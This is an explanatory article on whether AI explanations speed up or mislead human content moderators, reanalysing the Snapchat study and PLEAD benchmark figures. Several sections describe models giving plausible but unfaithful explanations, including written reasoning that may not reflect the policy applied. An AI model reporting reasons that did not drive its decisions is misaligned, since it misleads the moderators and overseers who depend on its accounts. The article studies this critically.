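# Do AI explanations help content moderators? Speed, accuracy and the cost of wrong explanations

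## What human moderators do and what an explanation can show them

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online service's rules and removing them or making them harder to see. Large social media platforms do much of this with software, but they also rely on professional moderators, whom the platform or a contractor employs and trains to judge posts against the platform's written rules (the policy). Researchers have proposed giving these moderators an explanation with each post: some indication, usually from a machine-learning model, of why the post seems to break a rule. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the aim is faster, more accurate and more consistent judgments.

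Few experiments have tested explanations on working moderators. In the main one, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators made decisions 7.4% faster when tags on the words of a post marked what was wrong with it. Most other studies have used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace and usually have no training in any platform's policy.

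### From flag to appeal

Suppose someone posts "immigrants are parasites", an example from Calabrese and colleagues. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, spoke to six companies for its 2023 report *Content moderation in user-to-user online services*, which describes the path such a post typically takes. Software first compares the post with databases of known banned material. It matches nothing, so it goes live within seconds. A classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, then flags it as a likely violation and attaches a degree of confidence. Other users may also report it, selecting the rule they think it breaks from a list.

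How a platform handles a post depends largely on how confident the model is in its prediction. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and separate enforcement software that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human review team. Posts sent for review join a queue and often stay visible while they wait. Ofcom notes that Meta orders its queue by how likely a post is to break the rules, how fast users are sharing it and how severe the harm could be.

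A moderator then opens the post, checks it against the policy and leaves it up, takes it down or, if the case is difficult, passes it to a more senior colleague. Moderators at Meta also label posts with the rule they broke, and the company trains its classifiers on those labels, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A moderator's mistake can therefore lead the classifiers to make mistakes on other posts.

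Users can usually appeal moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone, though a commentary on the legal affairs site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this doesn't require a person to read every complaint. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts 2,641 appeals against account locks for hate speech in the second half of 2025, of which 51 succeeded. This 2% success rate is not an error rate, because users choose whether to appeal and, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out, the second reviewer works with the same policy, training and tools as the first.

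It is hard to establish how many posts ever reach a person. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes an industry in which software decides essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a human, and people mostly measure the quality of the results. The platforms' own filings vary more. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to an EU database for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked about 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly it made them.

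### Why seconds matter

Moderators have very little time to review each post. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral researcher who interviewed moderators in India, found that they routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift and had 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a moderator described an average of 7 to 12 seconds. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) relies on an older estimate of 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each.

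Saving one second per item would free 25 minutes of a moderator's shift over 1,500 items. Snapchat users filed 907,230 in-app reports of hate speech in the second half of 2025, so saving one second on each would free at most about 250 hours of work. The actual saving could be smaller, because Snap does not publish how many of those reports a person read.

Time pressure also affects how moderators use automated help. Chatterjee watched moderators through screen sharing and saw them pick out the items they could assess quickly and leave the complicated ones. They also tended to let automated tools remove flagged words or phrases, because that was quicker than assessing the content themselves. A moderator who is short of time has a strong reason to use an explanation as a shortcut, whether or not it is right.

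Professional moderators already know a great deal that an explanation might contain. Reviewers at Meta spend at least 80 hours in training with a live instructor, and their review tool highlights slurs and offers pop-up definitions of certain words, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to help people who know the policy by heart less than crowdworkers who have only just read it. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from one group to the other.

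### One correct answer, set by policy

To count a moderator's mistakes, someone must first decide the right answers, and people disagree about what is hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to label data. Descriptive labelling records people's own views, while prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply one written standard, whatever they think of it.

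To see how much this matters, they gave 200 Twitter posts to 60 people in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% on personal feeling, 93.7% with the detailed guidelines and 72.5% with the short definition. Because people often agree by chance on a yes-or-no question, the researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

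Detailed rules can therefore bring people with different views to nearly the same answers, whereas a brief definition had no effect. Some platforms seem to have reached the same conclusion. Ofcom found that their internal guidelines have far more definitions, exceptions and examples than their public rules.

Moderation needs the prescriptive approach because a platform cannot leave a post up for the people who find it harmless and remove it for everyone else. But moderators who agree can still be wrong, since they may all be applying the same bad rule. The correct decision also depends on the platform's policy. The sample rule that Calabrese and colleagues print lists immigration status among its protected characteristics, the traits for which the policy forbids attacks on people, so "Immigrants are parasites" breaks that rule. On a platform whose list omitted immigration status, a moderator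 might correctly leave the post up. Röttger and colleagues add that no set of guidelines covers every case, so some personal judgment always remains.

### Six ways to present a verdict

A model that has flagged the example post could show a moderator its result in several ways. The generic and structured versions below follow Calabrese and colleagues, and the others are illustrations modeled on them.

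| Format | What the moderator sees alongside "immigrants are parasites" |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Violation: hate speech" |
| Generic explanation | The text of the rule against dehumanising people by comparing them to insects because of a protected characteristic |
| Structured explanation | "immigrants" tagged as target and protected characteristic; "are parasites" tagged as dehumanising comparison |
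| Highlighted words | "parasites" in colour, with no label |
| Free-text explanation | "The post likens immigrants to parasites, implying that they live off others and are less than human." |
| Counterfactual | "immigrants are workers": no violation |

Calabrese and colleagues use a standard from an earlier survey of abuse detection by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova. By that standard, an explanation should convey at least the writer's intent, the words that make the post abusive and the target of the abuse. A verdict alone conveys almost none of this. A generic explanation names the type of abuse, but it is the same for every post that breaks the same rule, so an experienced moderator learns little from it beyond the category.

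Highlighting shows the moderator a span, a continuous stretch of words in the post, but leaves them to work out why it matters. It helps little when the hatred is implied and no particular word expresses it. Structured explanations cover all three elements by giving each span a role. They are harder for the model to produce, because it has to find the right spans and also give each one the right role.

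Free text can explain what a post implies, which highlighted words cannot. But it takes longer to read, and the sentence in the table is several times longer than the post it explains. A sentence from a language model may also omit the target, the intent or the offending words.

A counterfactual is a minimal rewrite of the post that flips the classifier's verdict. By comparing the two versions, the moderator learns what the verdict depended on. Usually more than one rewrite would work. Changing "immigrants are parasites" to "immigrants are workers" draws attention to the insult, while changing it to "ticks are parasites", which would presumably also flip the verdict, draws attention to the target. Either rewrite shows the moderator what the classifier responds to, which may or may not match the policy.

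### How an explanation can fail

The most obvious failure is a wrong verdict. Calabrese and colleagues give the example "Women like me are scum? Shut up", in which the writer rejects an insult. Correct tags mark "Shut up" as disagreement. When the researchers deleted that tag to imitate a model's error, the remaining tags made the innocent post look like a violation.

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In another post from the same study, the writer describes travelling with their trans boyfriend and calls Muslim countries "full of terrorists". The post is hateful, but the tags in the altered explanation mark the boyfriend as the target. A moderator who trusts those tags still removes the post, so the error doesn't show up in a count of right and wrong decisions. It can still do harm, for instance if the platform then gives the author a false reason for the removal.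 A moderator who notices the wrong tag might also reject the correct verdict.

The hardest failure to notice is a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model decided, which researchers call an unfaithful explanation. For example, a classifier might have learned to flag almost any post containing the word "immigrants". When it flags a post comparing immigrants to parasites, a separate language model might cite the comparison as the reason, even though it played no part in the flag. The verdict is right and the stated reason is a good one under the policy, so the explanation does no harm on this post. But the same classifier will also flag "immigrants deserve better schools", and a moderator who has just read a run of sensible explanations may be slow to object. Moderators can't detect an unfaithful explanation by reading the post carefully, as they can a wrong verdict or a wrong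 reason, because the evidence is inside the model.

Any figure for how often explanations are "correct" therefore needs a definition of "correct". The figure may count right verdicts, right reasons, or only cases with both, and the same model will score differently on each.

### Time, accuracy and overreliance

Decision time is the number of seconds between a post appearing and the moderator judging it. Calabrese and colleagues measured it with their annotation platform, which logged when each post appeared and when the moderator moved on to the next. Decision time rightly includes the time spent reading the explanation, but it cannot distinguish a moderator who understood the post sooner from one who stopped reading it.

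Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the reference answer, so it depends on that answer being right. Calabrese and colleagues compared professional moderators' judgments with labels that originated with crowdworkers, although platforms normally treat the professionals' decisions as the truth. Some of the errors counted in such a comparison may be mistakes in the labels.

Overreliance means accepting a model's verdict or explanation when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know which explanations were wrong and collect judgments of the same or comparable posts with and without the explanation. Counting how often people agree with a mistaken model is not enough, because some would have made the same mistake unaided.

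An overall average can hide the mistakes that explanations cause when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 900 of 1,000 posts and wrong about the other 100. Working alone, moderators judge 90% of each group correctly, which makes 900 correct decisions. With explanations, they judge 95% correctly where the model is right and 50% where it is wrong, which makes 855 plus 50, or 905 correct decisions. Average accuracy has risen by half a percentage point, but mistakes on the posts the model got wrong have risen from 10 to 50.

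Platforms most need a human for these posts. If the classifier's errors cluster, for example on posts where members of a minority use a slur among themselves, the extra mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Because platforms tend to automate the cases where the classifier is most confident, it is likely to be wrong more often on the posts that reach a moderator than it is overall.

Average accuracy can hide frequent errors on one kind of post. Among the self-reported platform figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, YouTube's automated moderation of user content has an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall (the share of violating posts it catches) of 0.15%. When violations are rare, software can miss nearly all of them and still be right almost every time. An experiment on explanations can avoid this problem by including posts with explanations known to be wrong and reporting accuracy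 on them separately, as Calabrese and colleagues did.

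## How models produce explanations for a moderator, and how often they are right

A model can tag the parts of a post and derive its verdict from the tags, or it can reach a verdict first and another model can write the reasons afterwards. When the verdict is derived from the tags, a moderator who spots a wrong tag has a reason to doubt the verdict. Reasons written afterwards may sound sensible without reflecting how the verdict was reached.

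### From a written policy to tags

In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) devised the tags that Snapchat's moderators later saw. They started with the Alan Turing Institute's hate speech codebook, which resembles the guidelines platforms give their moderators. They turned each rule into an "intent", a kind of violation, with "slots" for the elements a post must contain to break the rule. The terms come from software that interprets requests. In "Call John", the intent is to make a call and "John" fills the slot for the contact.

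The three tags on "immigrants are parasites" fill every slot of the rule against dehumanisation. The policy does not protect professions, so "artists are parasites" fills only the slots for target and comparison, and the post is allowed even though it is insulting. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer this distinction from labelled examples.

To train and test a model, the researchers built a dataset called PLEAD, with 3,535 English posts.

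| Intent | Slots a post must fill | Posts in PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | Target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison | 883 (25%) |
| Threat | Target, protected characteristic, threatening speech | 585 (17%) |
| Derogation | Target, protected characteristic, derogatory or negative opinion | 994 (28%) |
| Support for hate crime | Hateful person, group or event; expression of support | 173 (5%) |
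| Not hateful | No complete set, or a complete set that the writer rejects | 900 (25%) |

A separate slot, "negative stance", covers writers who repeat hateful words to reject them. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" meets all the requirements of the derogation rule, but it isn't a violation because the writer objects to the claim.

The model's output is a tree, with the intent at the top, the slots below it and words from the post below the slots. The model, which builds on an older language model called BART, first writes an outline of the slots and then fills in the words. A fixed rule then determines the intent from the filled slots, but how the model chose and filled those slots is still as hard to know as with any neural network.

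PLEAD is harder than ordinary social media traffic because its posts come from an earlier project in which people tried to write sentences that would fool a hate speech classifier. Crowdworkers who had passed a quiz then marked the spans, with three sets of annotations per post. An expert reviewed half of the annotations and approved more than 90% in nearly every category. But valid annotations often differed, for example when a post contained two insults and one crowdworker marked the first while another marked the second.

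### What a score of 52.96% means

The best model in 2022 achieved a production F1 of 52.96%. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A "production" is one link in the tree, such as the one between the label "dehumanising comparison" and the word "parasites". The correct tree for "immigrants are parasites" has four links between labels and words, because "immigrants" appears under two labels and "are" and "parasites" each appear under one.

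Suppose the model tags "parasites" but leaves out "are". Its three links are all correct, so precision is 100%, recall is 75% and F1 is 86%. A moderator would barely notice the mistake. Now suppose it tags the whole phrase but labels it a derogatory opinion. Two of its four links are right, F1 is 50%, and the post appears to break a different rule. The full score also counts the links between the intent and the labels, which lowers the second score further.

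So 52.96% is not the share of explanations that were right. Calabrese and colleagues treated it roughly that way in the Snapchat study, where they showed moderators gold explanations, made by human annotators, because a model might be wrong "half the time". By the strictest count the model was wrong far more often, since only 13.88% of its trees matched the reference exactly. But on the non-hateful posts, where the researchers could compare crowdworkers with one another, the crowdworkers matched exactly only 21.59% of the time and scored a production F1 of 61.52%, so many of the model's mismatches must have been harmless.

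The 2022 model was better at deciding whether a post was hateful (F1 of 74.84%) than at naming the right intent (57.17%). Calabrese and colleagues read 50 of its outputs and found some mistakes that could badly mislead a moderator. In posts that mentioned several groups, the model often attached the insult to the wrong one. It also filled slots with words that weren't in the post, which could happen because it generates the text for each slot and isn't forced to copy from the post. For a post about the sexual behaviour of couples, it gave the target as "women", which the researchers attributed to stereotypes in the training data.

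Newer models have beaten that score. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on PLEAD and reached a production F1 of 69.93%, with 25.67% of trees exactly right. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.92% and 21.93% on the same measures. When asked for tags as well, both models scored only about two percentage points lower at naming the intent than versions trained to give the intent alone. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

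Scores fell sharply when the researchers generated posts that combined targets and insults in ways absent from the training data. Gemma's production F1 dropped to 22.95%. Replacing three quarters of its training data with synthetic posts, in which every group appeared equally often with every kind of abuse, raised this to 44.98%. Flaws in the test explain some of the shortfall, since only about 70% of the generated posts that an expert checked matched their reference trees. But the weakness also appeared in a related experiment, where Gemma tagged "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but not in one about Indigenous Australians. Tags are likely to be worse for groups that seldom appear in the training data.

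### Tags that start with GPT-4o

Marking spans by hand is slow, so *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label the training posts of three public datasets. The labels covered intents, such as threats and derogation, and mentions of social groups. The researchers trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, on these labels to tag posts. They then inserted its tags into the text and trained a third model, HateBERT, to judge the tagged posts. They also tested the tags on 100 crowdworkers.

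The researchers acknowledge that mistakes can pass from one stage to the next. For example, if GPT-4o labels insults as derogation even when the writer is objecting to them, the tagger would learn to do the same and mark "scum" in "Women like me are scum? Shut up". HateBERT, which has learned that derogation tags usually accompany hate, would then classify the post as hateful. The moderator would see a tag and a verdict that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same mistake. Occasional random errors by GPT-4o would do less damage, because the tagger learns from many examples and the errors do not form a pattern.

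The intent tags improved the verdicts. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, one of the datasets, HateBERT's F1 rose from 72.9% without tags to 79.1% with them. Tags for social groups lowered F1 to 61.1%, perhaps because mentioning a group is poor evidence of hatred. These scores measure only the verdicts, not how many of the tags were right.

### Explanations written after the vote

Communities on Reddit, called subreddits, set many of their own rules and rely on volunteer moderators. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for them from several small language models, called experts. In one version, seven experts each learned from the moderation decisions of a different subreddit. In another, five experts each specialise in one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam. The system weights each expert by how relevant it seems to the comment, then combines their votes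 into a decision.

GPT-4o then turns the record of votes and weights into an explanation. In the paper's example, the summary recommends a review for hate speech and warns of low consensus. Below that, the explanation shows the moderator that only two of five experts agreed, identifies the expert with the most weight, and quotes two suspicious phrases from the comment, "go back to your country" and "lmao".

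Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations by hand and found that all of them reflected the record, so the true failure rate is probably below about 2.5%. They only checked whether GPT-4o reported the decision accurately, and the decision itself could still be wrong. On 30 subreddits that the experts had not trained on, the best versions of the system had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.67.

The reasons are also weaker than a reader might expect from the 100% figure. The record includes the experts' votes but not the reasons for them. GPT-4o picks out the suspicious phrases itself, so those phrases may not have affected the votes. The reason in the summary comes from the expert with the most weight, which can be the wrong expert. One of the two methods for assigning weights uses a classifier that identified the right kind of violation in only 62% of test comments. Goyal and colleagues did not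 test whether the explanations helped moderators.

### Models that read the policy

A platform can now give a language model its written policy and ask for a verdict with reasons, without collecting tagged posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, which anyone can download, that take a policy and a post, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a smaller model with a similar mode, in which it cites the categories a post violates before giving its verdict.

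The training gives only weak grounds for thinking that the reasoning a model writes before its verdict is the basis for that verdict. OpenAI developed the method on an internal model, which it rewarded for matching the judgments of human experts. It did not directly reward or penalize the written reasoning of the public models, so good reasoning could earn a reward only by leading to good verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

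In OpenAI's own test, the larger public model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and the internal model 52.2%. These scores are low partly because the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a single wrong verdict made the whole answer wrong. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent. On an older public set of moderation examples with one label to match at a time, both public models had an F1 of 82.9%. All of these figures are for the models' verdicts, and OpenAI gives none for their reasons.

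More recent figures come from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026). For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, they collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images, and labelled them under Bluesky's policy. They then gave language models the same policy and compared the models' verdicts with the labels.

| Posts | Share that broke the policy | F1 of Gemini 3.5 | F1 of GPT-5.6 | F1 from flagging every post |
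|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Already labelled by Bluesky's moderation system | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Similar to those, but not labelled by Bluesky | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The last column, calculated here from the share of violations, shows the F1 score of a program that flags every post. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, an F1 of 0.92 is only slightly better than that program's score. In the random sample, 45% of Gemini's flags and 69% of GPT's were false alarms, though these rates are rough because the sample had only about 27 violations. The third group may be the closest to a moderator's queue, since its posts look suspicious but most break no rule. In that group, about a fifth of Gemini's flags were wrong, and it missed 13% of the violations.

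The researchers labelled the posts themselves and had no professional moderators to check the labels. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers gave the models its public guidelines and the rules of Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. Detailed guidelines similarly brought people's judgments closer together in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

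A high score on one policy may not carry over to another. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier that takes any written rule and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether content breaks it, and reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test of how well the classifier adapts to new rules. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, about thirteen times the share that broke the rules.

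### Right verdicts without the right reasons

The clearest evidence that a model can give a correct verdict with a faulty explanation comes from advertising. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, asked small models from OpenAI and Google whether 1,143 Instagram posts were adverts under the Dutch advertising code, and why. The best F1 for the verdicts was 0.93, but a simple statistical model based on word counts reached 0.88 without using the code, so accurate verdicts here are weak evidence that a model applied the rules.

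Two research assistants with legal training then checked explanations of 60 of the posts for errors. About 29% of the explanations cited no rule at all, and 21% had an unclear citation. Without a citation, a moderator has no rule to check the reasoning against, even if the reasoning is correct. Giving the models the full text of the code improved the explanations but didn't consistently improve the verdicts. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano fell from 0.92 to 0.90. A platform that chose its model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with worse explanations.

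Both models also did worse on ambiguous posts, where F1 dropped by more than 10 points. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends using language models mainly to automate easy cases and to give human experts reasons on hard ones. But the models are probably wrong most often on those hard cases.

For hate speech and other abuse, it is harder to say which reasons are right. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. One post directed a crude sexual insult at Christ and the reader. Google's Gemma 4 called it intolerance because it targeted Christian feeling, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 called it rude because of the language. When two of the researchers judged which model had quoted better support for posts where the labels differed, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25. Without an agreed answer,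 no one can calculate how often the reasons are right. PLEAD avoids much of this problem by breaking the policy into parts that annotators can mark, and its exact-match score of 25.67% comes closest to measuring how often the verdict and the reasons are both right.

A quotation from the policy also doesn't prove that the policy determined the verdict. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform's rules are only part of a model's instructions, and the company that built the model may have added others that take priority. They conclude that such models should only assist human decisions.

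## Professional moderators at Snapchat, with and without explanations

Models make so many mistakes when tagging posts that it is hard to tell whether correct tags would help a moderator. Calabrese and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by showing 25 Snapchat moderators gold explanations with a fixed share of deliberate errors mixed in. On average, structured explanations made the moderators faster and generic ones did not affect their speed, as the researchers had predicted.

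The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and Snapchat's owner, Snap, knew of no earlier study of how explanations affect professional moderators' speed. They did know of an experiment in which wrong explanations from GPT-3 changed crowdworkers' minds about posts.

Gold explanations let the researchers measure how much correct explanations help and which type helps most. But the moderators therefore worked with better explanations than any model could produce at the time.

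### Posts alone, with the rule, or with tags

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from PLEAD, which took about 12 hours per person and produced 60,000 judgments in all. A notice above each post described it as reported and potentially harmful, and the moderator chose "violation" or "no violation".

The moderators judged 800 posts in each of three settings. In the posts-alone setting, they saw only the post. In the generic setting, they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers had reworded to match Snapchat's internal policy. In the structured setting, they saw the post with tags on its words and a legend giving the role of each tag, such as target or dehumanising comparison.

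No moderator saw the same post twice, because people judge a post faster the second time. The researchers divided the posts into three blocks of 800 and used each block a third of the time in each setting, so an unusually easy block could not favour one setting. They also varied the order of the settings.

None of the 25 moderators was a new hire, and all had experience with abusive language and with text-only posts, though most Snapchat moderators usually deal with posts that combine several media. Their only training for the experiment was one example of each screen. The researchers told them that the platform was recording their times and asked them to judge the post and not the explanation.

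One moderator tested the screens beforehand by judging the same 100 posts in all three settings, and scored 93% each time. The researchers took this as a sign that the tags did not distract people into judging the explanation instead of the post.

The codebook behind PLEAD does not count a threat against a profession as hate speech, but social media platforms forbid threats against people whether or not they belong to a protected group. The researchers therefore read through PLEAD's non-hateful posts that contained threats or derogatory expressions and relabelled those aimed at people as violations.

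### How the researchers made the errors

Moderators normally see posts that someone or something has already flagged, so the researchers made 90% of the posts violations. Each setting had the same mix. In the structured setting, it looked like this:

| Posts | Tags shown | Verdict the tags imply | Reasons the tags give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 violations | Gold tags | Right | Right |
| 80 violations | Altered tags | Right | Wrong |
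| 80 posts that break no rule | Altered tags | Wrong | Wrong |

The imaginary model behind these tags was therefore right about the verdict 90% of the time, and about both the verdict and the reasons 80% of the time.

To alter the tags on a violation, the researchers removed one tag and invented another that kept the post in breach of the policy. On a post that broke no rule, they either invented tags or deleted the "negative stance" tag that marked the writer's objection. The paper prints one example of each kind:

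| Post | Original tags | Altered tags |
|---|---|---|
| "... my trans boyfriend apart from muslim countries, they are full of terrorists ..." | "muslim": protected characteristic. "terrorists": target and dehumanising comparison | "my trans boyfriend": target and protected characteristic. "terrorists": dehumanising comparison |
| "Women like me are scum? Shut up" | "Women": target and protected characteristic. "are scum": dehumanising comparison. "Shut up": negative stance | The same, without the tag on "Shut up" |

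The researchers worried that moderators would stop looking at the tags if the errors were silly, since earlier psychological research had found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. So they used only noun phrases as false targets and verb phrases as false threats, then checked and edited the results by hand. They also altered tags on real violations so that moderators could not learn that a strange tag meant a harmless post.

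All 800 posts in the structured setting carried tags that added up to a violation, so the tags could not help moderators tell which posts to leave up. Any time the tags saved must have come from directing moderators to the relevant words or from making them more willing to agree with the tags. The study also did not test the opposite mistake, in which a model presents a real violation as harmless.

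### The effect on decision time

The researchers dropped each moderator's first 20 posts in every setting, to allow time for getting used to the screen. (The paper gives this as 0.025% of the posts, but 20 out of 800 is 2.5%.) They also dropped any decision whose time was more than three standard deviations from that moderator's average.

Moderators worked at very different speeds. With posts alone, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03 seconds. To separate the effect of explanations from these differences, the researchers fitted two linear mixed-effects models:

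time ~ length + (1 | moderator)

time ~ setting + length + (1 | moderator)

The sign "~" means "depends on". *Time* is the number of seconds a moderator took over one post, and *length* is the length of that post, which matters because longer posts take longer to read. *Setting* records whether the moderator had an explanation. The term *(1 | moderator)* gives each moderator a personal baseline, so that the model compares slow people with themselves and not with fast people. Written as an equation, the fuller model is:

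time = a + b × setting + c × length + u + e

Here *a* is the overall baseline, *u* is how much a particular moderator's baseline differs from it, and *e* is the remaining variation. *Setting* is 0 for posts alone and 1 for posts with an explanation, so *b* is the number of seconds that an explanation adds to a decision. It is negative if explanations make decisions faster.

The two models differ only in the *setting* term. If explanations affect speed, the model with this term should fit the recorded times better. The researchers tested this separately for generic and structured explanations, comparing each with posts alone.

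| Explanation | Estimated effect per post | 95% interval | Test of the setting term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.02 s slower | 0.61 s faster to 0.65 s slower | χ² = 0.005, p = .94 |
| Structured | 1.34 s faster | 0.71 s to 1.97 s faster | χ² = 17.808, p < .001 |

The paper gives each estimate with a margin of plus or minus 0.32 seconds but doesn't say what kind of margin this is. It is almost certainly a standard error, because dividing 1.34 by 0.32 and squaring the result gives 17.5, close to the test statistic of 17.8. The intervals in the table are based on that interpretation.

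Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so a saving of 1.34 seconds is 7.4%, with a range of about 4% to 11%. Generic explanations may still have had a small effect, since they could have saved or added up to about half a second. The researchers did not directly compare the two formats, but the intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that tags worked better than the text of the rule.

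The interval for tags is probably too narrow. The model allows moderators to have different baselines but assumes that tags save everyone the same number of seconds. If some moderators benefit much more than others, as the individual results suggest, the uncertainty about moderators in general depends mostly on the number of moderators tested (25) and less on the number of decisions in the comparison (about 39,000). Letting the effect vary by moderator would show how much wider the interval should be.

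### What 1.34 seconds is worth

At 18.14 seconds per post, a moderator gets through about 198 posts an hour. At 16.80 seconds, the figure is about 214.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved per post | 1.34 | 0.71 to 1.97 |
| Extra posts per hour | 16 | 8 to 24 |
| Minutes saved per 800 posts | 18 | 10 to 26 |

Without explanations, 800 posts take about four hours, so the tags would free a little over half an hour in an eight-hour day spent entirely on judging posts. That is a worthwhile gain for a company with hundreds of moderators, but a small one for Snapchat's hate speech reports alone, where the tags would have saved at most about 340 hours, or a third of one full-time job, over the second half of 2025. The study did not consider the cost of producing the tags.

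It is unclear how the saving would apply to moderators who work faster. A fixed saving of 1.34 seconds would be 20% of the fastest Snapchat moderator's average time and 3% of the slowest's. If the saving is proportional to the time spent on each item, a moderator who spends ten seconds per item, in line with some accounts from other companies, would save about three quarters of a second.

### Who became faster, and when

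The researchers also compared each moderator's speed across the settings. With structured explanations, 9 of the 25 (36%) were significantly faster than with posts alone, 13 (52%) showed no significant change and 3 (12%) were slower. With generic explanations, 5 (20%) were faster, 13 (52%) showed no significant change and 7 (28%) were slower.

The overall standard error implies that the time per decision typically varied by around 30 seconds, so a moderator with average variation would have had to speed up by about three seconds per post to count as significantly faster. Some of the 13 may well have saved a second or two per post without showing a significant change.

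The results for generic explanations are odd. If explanations made no difference and nothing else affected speed, about one moderator in 25 should have crossed the threshold by chance. Twelve did, in both directions, while the average hardly moved. Something other than the explanations was evidently changing how fast people worked, and the order of the settings is the likeliest cause. The counts that Calabrese and colleagues give for each round show how much it mattered:

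| Setting and when moderators met it | Slower | No significant change | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, first | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Structured, second | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Structured, third | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Generic, first | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Generic, second | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Generic, third | 1 | 7 | 1 |

All seven moderators who saw the tags in the last round were faster with them, compared with two of the 18 who saw them earlier. The three who were slower with the tags had all seen them in the first round. The correlation between the round in which moderators saw the explanations and their effect was .66 for structured explanations and .41 for generic ones.

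Practice would produce much of this pattern. A moderator who starts with tags judges posts alone later, after seeing hundreds of similar posts, so posts alone look fast. For someone who finishes with tags, practice makes the tags look fast instead. The researchers think that PLEAD's posts were unfamiliar enough to slow everyone down in the first round, and 12 of the 25 moderators said afterwards that the posts differed from the ones they usually judge.

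The 36% figure depends on how many moderators happened to see the tags last, so it is not a good estimate of how many benefit from them.

Practice is less likely to explain the average time saving, because the researchers rotated the order of the settings. According to the paper's text, posts alone came first for 8 moderators, generic explanations for 8 and structured explanations for 9, although the chart for generic explanations shows 9. Going by the charts, moderators saw the tags slightly earlier on average than posts alone, so practice should have slightly favoured posts alone. Practice also cannot easily explain why only one of the nine moderators who saw generic explanations last was faster with them. The researchers make a similar argument, and add that two moderators were faster with tags despite seeing them first.

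Another possibility is that tags help only once a moderator has become familiar with the material. That would be encouraging for platforms, because their moderators know their own queues well. Including the round in the mixed-effects model, and letting the effect of tags differ between rounds, would help test this.

### Accuracy when nine posts in ten are violations

The researchers did not expect explanations to improve accuracy, and they found no significant change with either type. They measured accuracy mainly to make sure moderators were not trading it for speed.

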